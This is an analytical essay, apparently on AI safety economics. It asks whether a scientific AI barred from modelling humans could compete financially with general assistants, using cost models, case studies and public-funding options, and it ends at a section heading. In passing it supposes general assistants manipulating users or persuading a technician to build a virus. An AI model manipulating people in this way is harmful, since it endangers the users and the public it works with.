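AI has already entered chip layout in a form that needs no human model. The best-known example is *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published in *Nature* in 2021. Their AI placed a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, on a grid one at a time. When it had finished, a program scored the layout:

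score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires need to run through the same space, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much each one matters. The AI learned to get higher scores by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of Google's engineers, and Google used the system for its own AI chips.

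The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but experts have argued about the result for years. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and a commercial Cadence tool usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego team hadn't first trained the AI on other chips, as the original method required, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the complaints and let the paper stand with an addendum.

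Google's continued use of its AI layout method is fair evidence that the method is useful, but weak evidence that it beats the best alternatives. Outsiders can't test this on Google's own chips because the designs are secret. Most chip companies are just as secretive, so a newcomer with a better layout AI would probably have to prove its advantage to each customer separately.

Two established chip-design software companies have added reinforcement learning to their products. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence introduced Cerebrus in 2021. Both programs try different settings for ordinary design tools and learn which settings produce a faster, smaller or more efficient chip. They may be the closest thing to a restricted AI with a large paying market, but neither company reports how much its program earns. Both companies also reached customers through tools those customers already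 licensed, an advantage no newcomer has.

### New companies and general language models

Investors still back newcomers such as Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini, which raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. Quilter, a much smaller company, uses reinforcement learning to lay out circuit boards and trains its AI on the physics of circuits instead of on human-designed boards. In late 2025 it announced that its AI had laid out a working computer with 843 parts. Engineers spent about 38 hours on the project, compared with an estimated 428 hours by hand. This is one project, described by the company that sells the product, but it suggests that a developer can train some engineering AI without human examples and still have something to sell.

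Other companies are moving toward general models. ChipAgents, a California startup, uses language models to write and check circuit code. Synopsys launched an assistant in 2023 that ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so engineers could ask for help in ordinary English. Cadence bought the startup ChipStack in 2025 and released an AI agent under that name a few months later. The agent reads specifications, writes circuit code and plans tests, and it can use models from OpenAI or Nvidia.

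These companies have good reasons to want language models, because chip engineers spend much of their day reading documents, working out what a colleague meant and finding out why a test failed, and the older tools do little of this. It is less clear whether assistants will earn much. When Cadence presented its results in October, analysts pressed it on how much of its growth came from AI agents rather than hardware (Hsiao, 2026, *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI*).

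The trend still makes the industry a weaker precedent. EDA companies earned their steady profits when no rival's tools could interpret an engineer's request. A restricted system would have to compete with certified tools that come with an assistant. Its developer could instead sell it as an engine for general assistants to use, much as engineers use placement software now. But the assistant's owner would then deal with the customer and could switch to another engine at any time. The combined product would also contain a model of humans, so the customer would lose most of the protection from manipulation that the restriction was meant to provide.

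## Training costs and competition from general models

Once an AI is trained, serving one more customer costs little, so the cost of training matters less to a developer that can sell to many people. If an AI costs $10 billion a year to develop and $2 per job to run, its developer has to charge $12 per job to break even on 1 billion jobs a year, but only $3.43 on 7 billion. Spreading a fixed cost over sales is called *amortization*. Chip-design software companies also have large fixed costs, but their main rivals sell to the same engineers. A restricted system's rivals could spread the cost of one model over chemistry, customer service and everything else people buy from a general assistant.

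### What frontier developers spend

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing power to develop its models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax had spent nearly four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers, and Z.ai about twenty times as much. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion.

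Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than four times the figure for the same months of 2025. That total covers both developing and running models. If development accounted for 60 percent of computing costs, as it did in 2025, it cost about $11 billion.

Small or uncertain buyers also pay more for computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the company's amended share prospectus, this costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer needs confidence in its future sales to sign a long contract, and the developer of a restricted system would have less reason for confidence.

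Anthropic has made commitments of this kind totaling about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including at least $121.3 billion to Google. About half falls due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is close to Anthropic's current revenue. Tully found that the first version of the prospectus listed $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70 percent of them by value.

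The developer of a restricted system wouldn't have to match those sums, because much of the capacity is for serving Anthropic's customers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the clusters for training the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. But it put the cost of developing each model in the billions, since a developer can use the same chips for years. $10 billion a year is a reasonable round figure for a company competing at the frontier today.

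### A break-even model

Let *F* be the yearly cost of developing an AI. Let *H* be the margin on human-facing work, meaning what customers pay for it minus the cost of running the AI for them, and let *T* be the margin on technical work. A general developer breaks even if

*H* + *T* ≥ *F*

A restricted developer has no human-facing work to sell, so it breaks even only if *T* ≥ *F*. If *T* is smaller, its funding gap is *F* − *T*.

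Suppose *F* is $10 billion, *H* is $30 billion and *T* is $5 billion. The technical margin might come from a billion jobs that sell for $7 each and cost $2 to run. The table shows what each developer would earn if it had the whole market for the work it can do, first at $7 a job and then at $4.50, after competition has halved the technical margin.

| Billions of dollars a year | General developer | Restricted developer |
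|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 10 | 10 |
| Human-facing margin | 30 | 0 |
| Technical margin | 5 | 5 |
| Result at the original price | Profit of 25 | Funding gap of 5 |
| Result after the technical margin halves | Profit of 22.5 | Funding gap of 7.5 |

In practice the two would share the technical market. If each held half of that market at $4.50 a job, the restricted developer's margin would be $1.25 billion and its gap would be $8.75 billion.

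Prices could fall further than that. Suppose the two developers offer equally good technical work and split the market at $7, so that each earns $2.5 billion from it. If the general developer cuts its price to $6 and wins every customer, it earns $4 billion. The restricted developer then has a reason to charge $5, because it has already paid for training and would earn more at any price above $2 than it would with no customers. The two keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2, the *marginal cost* of one more job. At that price, neither recovers any training costs from technical work. The general developer can still pay for training out of its margin on human-facing work, but the restricted developer can't pay for it. An investor who expects this won't fund the restricted system, so the general developer may never have to cut its price.

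AI companies do compete on price, though less fiercely than this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". Sacra finds that customers often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), prices at the bottom of the market are below the cost of serving customers, and lenders cover the difference. If technical work sold for $1.50 a job, the restricted developer would lose money on every sale and do better to close, leaving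 a gap of the full $10 billion. But none of these figures separates technical work from the rest, so they don't show whether the margin on technical work would halve.

### How real developers differ from the model

The model's two margins add up to $35 billion, which is roughly the right size for Anthropic. If 40 percent of Anthropic's computing costs went on serving customers, it had about $26 billion left from nine months of revenue after paying those costs, or $34 billion a year. The $5 billion for technical work also fits the earlier estimate that a restricted system could compete for $6 billion to $33 billion of the $130 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI take in.

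But Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the nine months, not a profit of anything like $25 billion, because it also has to pay for staff, sales and much else. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone. So OpenAI's investors are paying for much of the research that, in the model, human-facing profits pay for.

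This doesn't help a restricted developer while the investment lasts. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A company with that much cash can keep its prices low for years. If investors lost patience, general developers would have to charge more, and a restricted system could earn more too.

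General developers don't automatically make large margins on human-facing products either. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every dedicated model developer that You and Bye checked, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026. A restricted system with a good product could earn more than a general assistant that few people choose.

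The funding gap would also return with each new model. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A restricted system could do some of the research needed for this, since much of it is technical, but its developer would have less revenue to spend on chips for experiments. A government or donor covering the losses would probably have to do so every year to keep the system from falling behind.

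### What narrow scientific models cost

The model gives a restricted system the same development cost as a general one. That is plainly false for narrow tools. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2020 protein-structure system, on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At Google's public prices at the time, the run would have cost about $34,000. Training GraphCast, DeepMind's 2023 weather model, took about four weeks on 32 newer chips, or roughly $70,000 at public prices. Genome models cost more. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and Nvidia released in 2025, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, using more than 2,000 chips for several months. At $2.50 an hour per chip, three months would cost about $11 million, roughly a thousandth of the $10 billion assumed for a restricted system.

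These are the costs of final training runs only. They exclude salaries, failed experiments and data. AlphaFold took a large team years to develop. The American operators of the Protein Data Bank have estimated that replacing its measured structures would cost about $20 billion, at roughly $100,000 each. Public money paid for most of those measurements, and DeepMind used them for free. A developer that wanted a similar model for batteries or catalysts might find no such archive and have to pay for the experiments itself.

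Narrow tools also sell only to the people who need them. Hubinger's STEM AI would cover all of science and engineering, and only language models come close to that breadth.

### Language models built for one field

In November 2022 Meta released a language model for science, which Taylor and colleagues described in *Galactica* (2022). The model, also called Galactica, had 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and learned from 48 million papers, along with textbooks, code and other reference material. It scored 20.4 percent on MATH, a test of competition problems for high-school students, while PaLM, a general Google model more than four times its size, scored 8.8 percent. Training on scientific material had evidently helped. But Galactica also wrote false statements in the confident style of a journal article, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.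 Four months later OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model that scored about 42 percent on MATH.

BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023, had a similar fate. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 on questions about companies' financial reports. GPT-4 answered 76 percent correctly and BloombergGPT 43 percent, though BloombergGPT was still better at picking out names in financial documents. Training BloombergGPT took 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.6 million at $2 an hour. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's Sam Altman. That is around forty times as much, but OpenAI could spread the cost over every kind of customer, while Bloomberg had built its model for finance alone.

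Neither BloombergGPT nor Galactica closely resembles a restricted system. About half of BloombergGPT's training text was general, and nobody tried to remove material about people from the papers used to train Galactica. But both models show how quickly a cheap specialist model can lose its lead to an expensive general one.

### Whether science needs general text

Galactica might have lost because it was small, or because it had read too little outside science. A Google model called Minerva helps to separate these explanations. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz and colleagues took versions of PaLM that had already learned from general text and trained them further on mathematics and scientific papers. The computation needed to train such a model is roughly

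computation = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Galactica processed 450 billion tokens, counting repeats, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Training the middle-sized Minerva, which had 62 billion parameters, took about 3.4 × 10²³ operations on about 900 billion tokens, most of them from general text. With almost the same amount of computation, Minerva scored 27.6 percent on MATH, compared with Galactica's 20.4 percent. General text followed by technical text worked at least as well as technical text alone, but the comparison isn't clean because Minerva's technical text was heavy in mathematics while Galactica's covered many sciences.

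Longpre and colleagues (2023) tested the removal of data more directly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 fairly small language models, leaving different sources out of the training text. Removing web pages or books generally did the most harm, and they recommended including as varied a mixture as possible. A restricted developer would have to leave out much of both sources because they are full of information about people. The medical filtering by Rathi and Radford did not noticeably harm performance on other subjects, but it removed only one topic.

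An AI can learn some technical subjects without human text. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system from DeepMind and New York University that learned from about 100 million computer-generated proofs. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about as many as an average gold medalist. A computer can generate unlimited geometry problems and check every answer, but it can't do this for experimental biology.

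Even in mathematics, specialist systems did not keep their advantage for long. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which writes proofs for a computer to check, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit.

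Nobody has published a test of how much scientific reasoning ability a large model loses when its developer removes as much information about people as possible. A restricted system might well be cheaper to train because it would process less text. But developers increasingly teach models to reason by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power. The developer of a restricted system would depend on this method more because it couldn't use people's judgments of each step. If the halved technical margin of $2.5 billion is right, the system could cost at most a quarter as much as its general rival and still break even, and it would have to be nearly as good as that rival to earn the margin.

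### Mathematics and physics in 2026

General models now do some technical work better than almost anyone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge says a person guided the approach at first and Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Earlier that year, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who set agents to work on open mathematical problems sometimes had no formal training in mathematics. People without that training would find a restricted system harder to use because it needs precise specifications.

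In physics, progress has been just as fast, but the results are less dramatic. In February 2025, the best models failed to solve most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025). Twenty months later, Chandra and colleagues gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day. Most of the problems extend a known method to a new case, such as adapting a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess.

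OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. In several cases where it seemed to have made a mistake, the specialists found that their own solutions were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, solved 27. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorized much of the physics literature. The agents attempted each problem only once under each condition, so small differences in their scores may be due to chance.

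Prices matter as much as scores for a restricted system. Astra cost an average of $2.33 a problem at OpenAI's list prices, compared with $4.81 for Opus and 75 cents for DeepSeek. If a restricted system matched Astra's accuracy and its developer made a dollar on each calculation, the developer would have to sell 10 billion calculations to recover $10 billion.

General models are much worse at carrying out a whole research project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 projects that physicists had done themselves into tasks for AI agents. An agent gets a brief like one a senior scientist might give at the start of a project, and has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it has to get the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicist considers essential. Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 27.4 percent (46 of 168 attempts).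 It got the numbers right in 45.8 percent of attempts.

You and colleagues had people examine all 168 attempts by Astra at a slightly lower setting. Nine had failed because of errors in the grading. Astra seldom failed for lack of knowledge. In 48 percent of the failures its reasoning wasn't rigorous enough, as when it checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34 percent it lacked an expert's sense of what mattered, such as which source of error in an experiment was the largest. (Some attempts failed for more than one reason.)

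This leaves room for a better scientific AI, but training on more physics text probably wouldn't produce one. A developer of restricted AI might make its system more rigorous by rewarding only results that survive independent checks, though a developer of general AI could do the same. In 26 percent of the failures, Astra missed or misunderstood part of the instructions, sometimes where the physicists thought an expert would have understood them. A restricted system would probably make more of these mistakes. Chandra and colleagues add that agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck, and they think people still have to set the direction.

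Astra and Claude may lead in physics because their developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year, while no one has put comparable money into a system barred from modeling humans. Their lead therefore doesn't prove that an AI has to understand people to be good at physics. An investor would still have to compare the restricted system with the general models that customers can already buy.

### Where specialized systems still lead

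*AI in 2030* identified two fields in which specialized tools gave the best predictions, weather and the structures and interactions of biological molecules. Both have decades of measurements in a standard form, and the patterns in those measurements are hard to express in words. Specialized models are also fast. GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures when DeepMind introduced it. Companies with large private collections of measurements, such as drug companies, could have a similar advantage, since developers of general models can't train on data they don't have.

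General assistants can use these tools too. Sacra describes a scientific workbench from Anthropic that connects Claude to databases and analysis programs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. The agents used 210 million tokens, which would cost at most $4,200 at the list price of Opus 5.5.

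The cheapest way to build a restricted system may therefore be to build many narrow models instead of a single AI for all of science. Training fifty models at $10 million each would cost $500 million. Even if salaries, failed experiments and data tripled the total to $1.5 billion, it would still be less than the halved technical margin of $2.5 billion. The developer could break even by winning 60 percent of that margin, or less if the models stayed useful for several years. But it would be selling predictions about proteins, weather and materials, and many customers in the technical market want an AI that can work out which prediction they need.

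## Paying for a restricted system out of general-assistant revenue

A company that already sells a general assistant could also build a restricted system and cover its losses with the assistant's profits. This arrangement, called a *cross-subsidy*, would support the restricted system with income from human-facing uses, which it can't earn itself.

The subsidy would have to be larger than an independent developer's funding gap. In the break-even example, an independent developer spends $10 billion a year and loses $5 billion. If a company's general assistant already does the technical work, the restricted system would mostly take customers from that assistant, so the company's profits would fall by nearly the full $10 billion.

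OpenAI and Anthropic don't have such profits yet, so their investors would pay the subsidy. Alphabet, which owns Google, could pay it out of advertising.

### What the company would get for its money

Science is good for a company's reputation. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*). A prize like that also helps the company recruit scientists who would happily work on proteins but never on a chatbot, and the company can then ask them for help with its other products.

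The two systems could share chips as well as staff. Anthropic spends roughly $10 billion a year on computing to serve its customers, if it still divides its computing between service and development as it did in 2025. Some of that capacity is idle at night, when customers use an assistant less. If a tenth is idle on average, the unused time is worth $1 billion a year, enough to train a hundred narrow models at $10 million each. But using it for training would give up some revenue, because developers already sell some of that time at half price to customers who can wait for their answers.

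A restricted system could also be a hedge against a ban on general assistants. Suppose keeping the system up to date costs $1.5 billion a year, and the company sees a 5 percent chance of a ban each year. The hedge pays only if having the system ready would be worth at least $30 billion when the ban came. At a 1 percent chance, it would have to be worth $150 billion, more than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

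### Alphabet, AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its losses for years. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its revenue rose from £265.5 million to £826.2 million. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, DeepMind dealt mainly with other Alphabet companies, and one source called the prices they paid potentially "entirely arbitrary". DeepMind (2025) reported a profit of £174 million for 2024, on more than £1.3 billion of revenue from research and other services to the group. These profits are therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind's science could earn from outsiders. Alphabet could afford to fund DeepMind, since its own profit in 2024 was about $100 billion.

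DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and helped set up a free public database of predicted protein structures, which grew to more than 200 million entries. DeepMind shared less after Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs to make money from the technology. When the two companies presented AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code for six months and then released it for noncommercial use only. Isomorphic's newer drug-design models are proprietary.

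Outside investors now share the cost with Alphabet. Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced its first outside funding, $600 million, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $2.1 billion, from investors including Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's Temasek and a British government fund. Alphabet took part in both rounds. A rich parent company can evidently support scientific AI until others will invest. But AlphaFold was cheap to train and covers one field. Alphabet has not paid for an AI that works across the sciences without modeling humans, and its broad AI, Gemini, is a general model rather than a restricted one.

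### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, supported a much larger research organization, Bell Labs, for decades. Bell Labs invented the transistor and the modern solar cell. It had about 15,000 employees in the late 1960s and 25,000 in the early 1980s, when its budget was $2 billion a year (roughly $7 billion in today's money), according to the Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026).

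Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and a reasonable profit, and much of its research counted as a cost. Research spending of $2 billion a year came to about $25 for each of the roughly 80 million American households of the time. No rival could win those customers by skipping the research and charging less. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such protection, because they sell to many of the same customers and have both been cutting prices.

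Bell Labs also shows how regulatory goodwill can benefit a company. The government brought an antitrust case against AT&T in 1949. According to PBS, public opinion was turning against the company, partly for fear that it would hoard important inventions, and it decided to share the transistor before the case was over. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. In return it had to license its existing patents free of charge, as *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* explains, and its later ones for reasonable royalties. Bunk adds that the settlement barred AT&T from any new business outside communications, including computers. The goodwill did not last, and the government sued again in 1974. AT&T broke up ten years later.

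*Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Butler, 2010) says that AT&T could no longer justify paying for basic research after its breakup. Butler also finds that, while it was a monopoly, AT&T often delayed its own inventions to earn an adequate return on them. A company with a profitable general assistant might also delay any discovery that threatened it.

### Meta's protein team

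Meta's researchers were among the first to train large language models on proteins, and in 2022 they published more than 600 million predicted structures. Meta disbanded the team in August 2023, during what Mark Zuckerberg called the company's "year of efficiency" (Goldman, 2024, *Meta axed his AI biology research team*). Meta made a profit of $39 billion that year and could easily have afforded to keep the team, but protein research did little for its advertising business.

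The team's leader, Alexander Rives, founded EvolutionaryScale with former colleagues and raised $142 million. In November 2025 its team joined Biohub, a nonprofit research organization founded by Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025). Biohub now gives its protein models away. In a little over two years, the research had moved from Meta to private investors to a charity. The problem was that the work had no protected place in Meta's budget, not that the models were restricted, since nobody had asked them to understand people. A restricted system inside an AI company would be just as easy to cut.

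### What today's science programs run on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have science programs, but the broad ones depend on general models.

| Program | What it runs on | Does it model humans? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology | Yes |
| GPT-4b micro (OpenAI) | A scaled-down GPT-4o with extra training, mostly on proteins | Probably, to some extent |
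| Claude Science (Anthropic) | The ordinary Claude models | Yes |
| Microsoft Discovery | General language models that direct scientific tools | Yes |
| MatterGen and Aurora (Microsoft) | Separate models trained on crystal structures and on weather and other environmental data | No |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model's abilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, so it presumably understands people about as well. The extra training makes it more efficient, and on long genomics problems it used 31 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026).

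GPT-4b micro comes closest to a separate scientific language model. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how Retro Biosciences, a startup in which Sam Altman has invested, used the model to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. More than 30 percent of its suggestions for one protein worked better than the natural version, while fewer than 10 percent succeed in typical screens. But OpenAI started from GPT-4o because it wanted the general model's existing knowledge, and it hasn't made GPT-4b micro broadly available.

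*Claude Science (beta)* describes Anthropic's scientific workbench as an app, "not a model", though Claude can use it to run specialized models such as Evo 2. Only narrow systems such as MatterGen and Aurora are trained separately and contain no models of humans.

These companies do subsidize some science. Anthropic offered up to $30,000 in credits to each of up to 50 projects (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). That is at most $1.5 million, or about 18 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils Claude Science for scientific research* (2026) reports that the company is also starting its own drug programs for neglected diseases. OpenAI sponsors access for university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

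But Anthropic and OpenAI also expect to make money from scientists. Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool* quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, as wanting "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude. OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, costs $25 per million output tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), compared with $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A restricted system would compete with these products for the same customers.

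General models are also starting to do the work of the narrow ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, compared with 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model. The comparison is loose because the experiments were separate. Specialized models also still supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which designs to test. On a computer benchmark, however, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. An executive looking for savings could reasonably question paying for a second system.

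### What the computing power could earn

Chips that train a restricted system can't serve customers of the general assistant at the same time. The value of the chips' best alternative use is their *opportunity cost*, which for an AI company can be much higher than their price.

If 40 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 went to serving customers, each dollar spent on that computing brought in about $4.40. A block of 10,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each would cost $25,000 an hour.

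| Use of the block for one year | What it brings in |
|---|---|
| Renting it to another company | $219 million |
| Serving a general assistant, at Anthropic's average | About $970 million |
| Developing a restricted system that earns 50 cents for each dollar of development cost | About $110 million |

The last row is an optimistic estimate because it assumes the restricted system has the whole technical market before any price war. Even so, the general assistant earns nearly nine times as much.

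That average may overstate what one more block would earn. If every paying customer already has enough capacity, the extra chips would serve free users or stand idle, and the opportunity cost would fall to the rental price or lower. But capacity seems scarce now. Anthropic's heavy spending on expensive short-term rentals suggests that it expected to profit from the extra chips.

The block of chips could also go toward the next general model. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by about $5 billion a month between July and October. If diverting chips to a restricted system delayed that growth by one month, the company would lose about $5 billion of revenue over the following year.

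OpenAI and Anthropic could defend some spending of this kind to investors because both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social mission against profit. That would be harder while the company was losing money and asking the public to buy its shares. A subsidy of a few hundred million dollars for narrow models might survive pressure from investors, but one of $10 billion a year would pay for about as much computing as Anthropic uses to serve all its customers.

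### Whether the subsidy would make anyone safer

The main objection to cross-subsidy is that the company would still be running a general assistant, the kind of AI that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, and would need it to sell well to pay for the restricted system. Suppose a general assistant has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster and a restricted system has a 0.1 percent chance. A company that runs both has a total risk of about 1.1 percent a year, slightly more than if it ran only the assistant.

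The restricted system reduces risk only if it does work the general assistant would otherwise have done. The company could reserve it for the most hazardous research, such as work on dangerous viruses, cyberattacks or the design of more powerful AI. An AI that can design a virus is more dangerous if it can also persuade a technician to make the virus. If this change halved the general assistant's risk, the company's total risk would fall to about 0.6 percent.

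For this to work, the company would also have to remove the hazardous abilities from its general assistant, perhaps by filtering its training data. Otherwise an employee in a hurry could give the assistant work meant for the restricted system. But removing those abilities would drive away some of the scientific customers the company is trying to win. OpenAI has done the opposite, training GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model still refuses malicious requests. Its main safeguard is vetting customers, which doesn't protect them from an AI that might manipulate them. A restricted system would be most useful in this sort of product, where the customers are few, expert and used to giving precise instructions.

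A company could also keep a restricted system ready in case governments later ban general assistants. Society would then lose less from a ban, which might make governments more willing to impose one. But a system that nobody updates soon falls behind, and the ban would cut off the income that pays for the updates. To cover a $5 billion gap for each of the five years after a ban, the company would need to have saved about $22 billion, assuming 5 percent interest. Few companies would save that much in case their main product became illegal, and most would find it cheaper to lobby against the ban.

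## Public money, prizes and government purchasing

AI companies are unlikely to cover a restricted system's losses for long, so its supporters would probably have to ask governments for money. They have a reason to help, because most of the value of research goes to people other than the inventor. Governments can pay in six main ways.

| Instrument | What it pays for | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk of failure |
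|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Researchers' work | Before results | Government |
| Public computing power | Time on government-funded chips | During the work | Government |
| Tax credit | A share of research spending | After the developer has spent the money | Mostly the developer |
| Prize | A specified result | After success | Developer |
| Advance market commitment (a promise to buy a product not yet made) | Each unit, at a promised price | As buyers take delivery | Developer, except for the risk that nobody buys |
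| Procurement preference | Products the government uses itself | On delivery | Developer |

A developer has to pay for training before it can sell anything, so it matters when public money arrives. A $10 billion grant would let it start at once. To compete for a prize, it would first have to find investors. If they saw an even chance of success and no other income, they would want a prize of more than $20 billion before putting up $10 billion. Real prizes are much smaller. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight went in 2004 to a team whose backer, Paul Allen, had spent more than twice that.

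An open prize might also go to a general assistant. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, a general assistant, though the institute hasn't awarded the prize yet. Tax credits have a similar flaw. Britain's main scheme returns about 16 percent of qualifying research spending to loss-making companies, including developers of general AI. A credit limited to restricted systems would have to cover half of a $10 billion development cost to close a $5 billion gap.

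A government can favor restricted systems only if it can recognize them, and there is no accepted test for whether a system lacks models of humans. This problem is easier to get around with grants, because the contract can specify which data the developer may train on and the funder can send inspectors. A prize committee that sees only the finished AI would have much less evidence.

Procurement preferences cost the government little but would also do little for a restricted developer. Under "Buy American" rules, American agencies comparing offers for ordinary goods generally add 20 percent to the price of a foreign offer when the cheapest domestic offer comes from a large company. If they did the same for general assistants that charged $4.50 a job, a restricted developer could charge $5.40 and still win the contract. In the earlier break-even example, a restricted developer with half the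 technical market lost $8.75 billion a year. At an extra 90 cents a job, it would need nearly 10 billion government jobs to recover that, but the whole market in the example was only 1 billion jobs. Government buying can still matter a great deal to a new industry. In the early 1960s, American military and space programs bought almost all the integrated circuits that companies made. But agencies now get general AI very cheaply. In 2025 OpenAI offered them ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year.

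### Two vaccine programs

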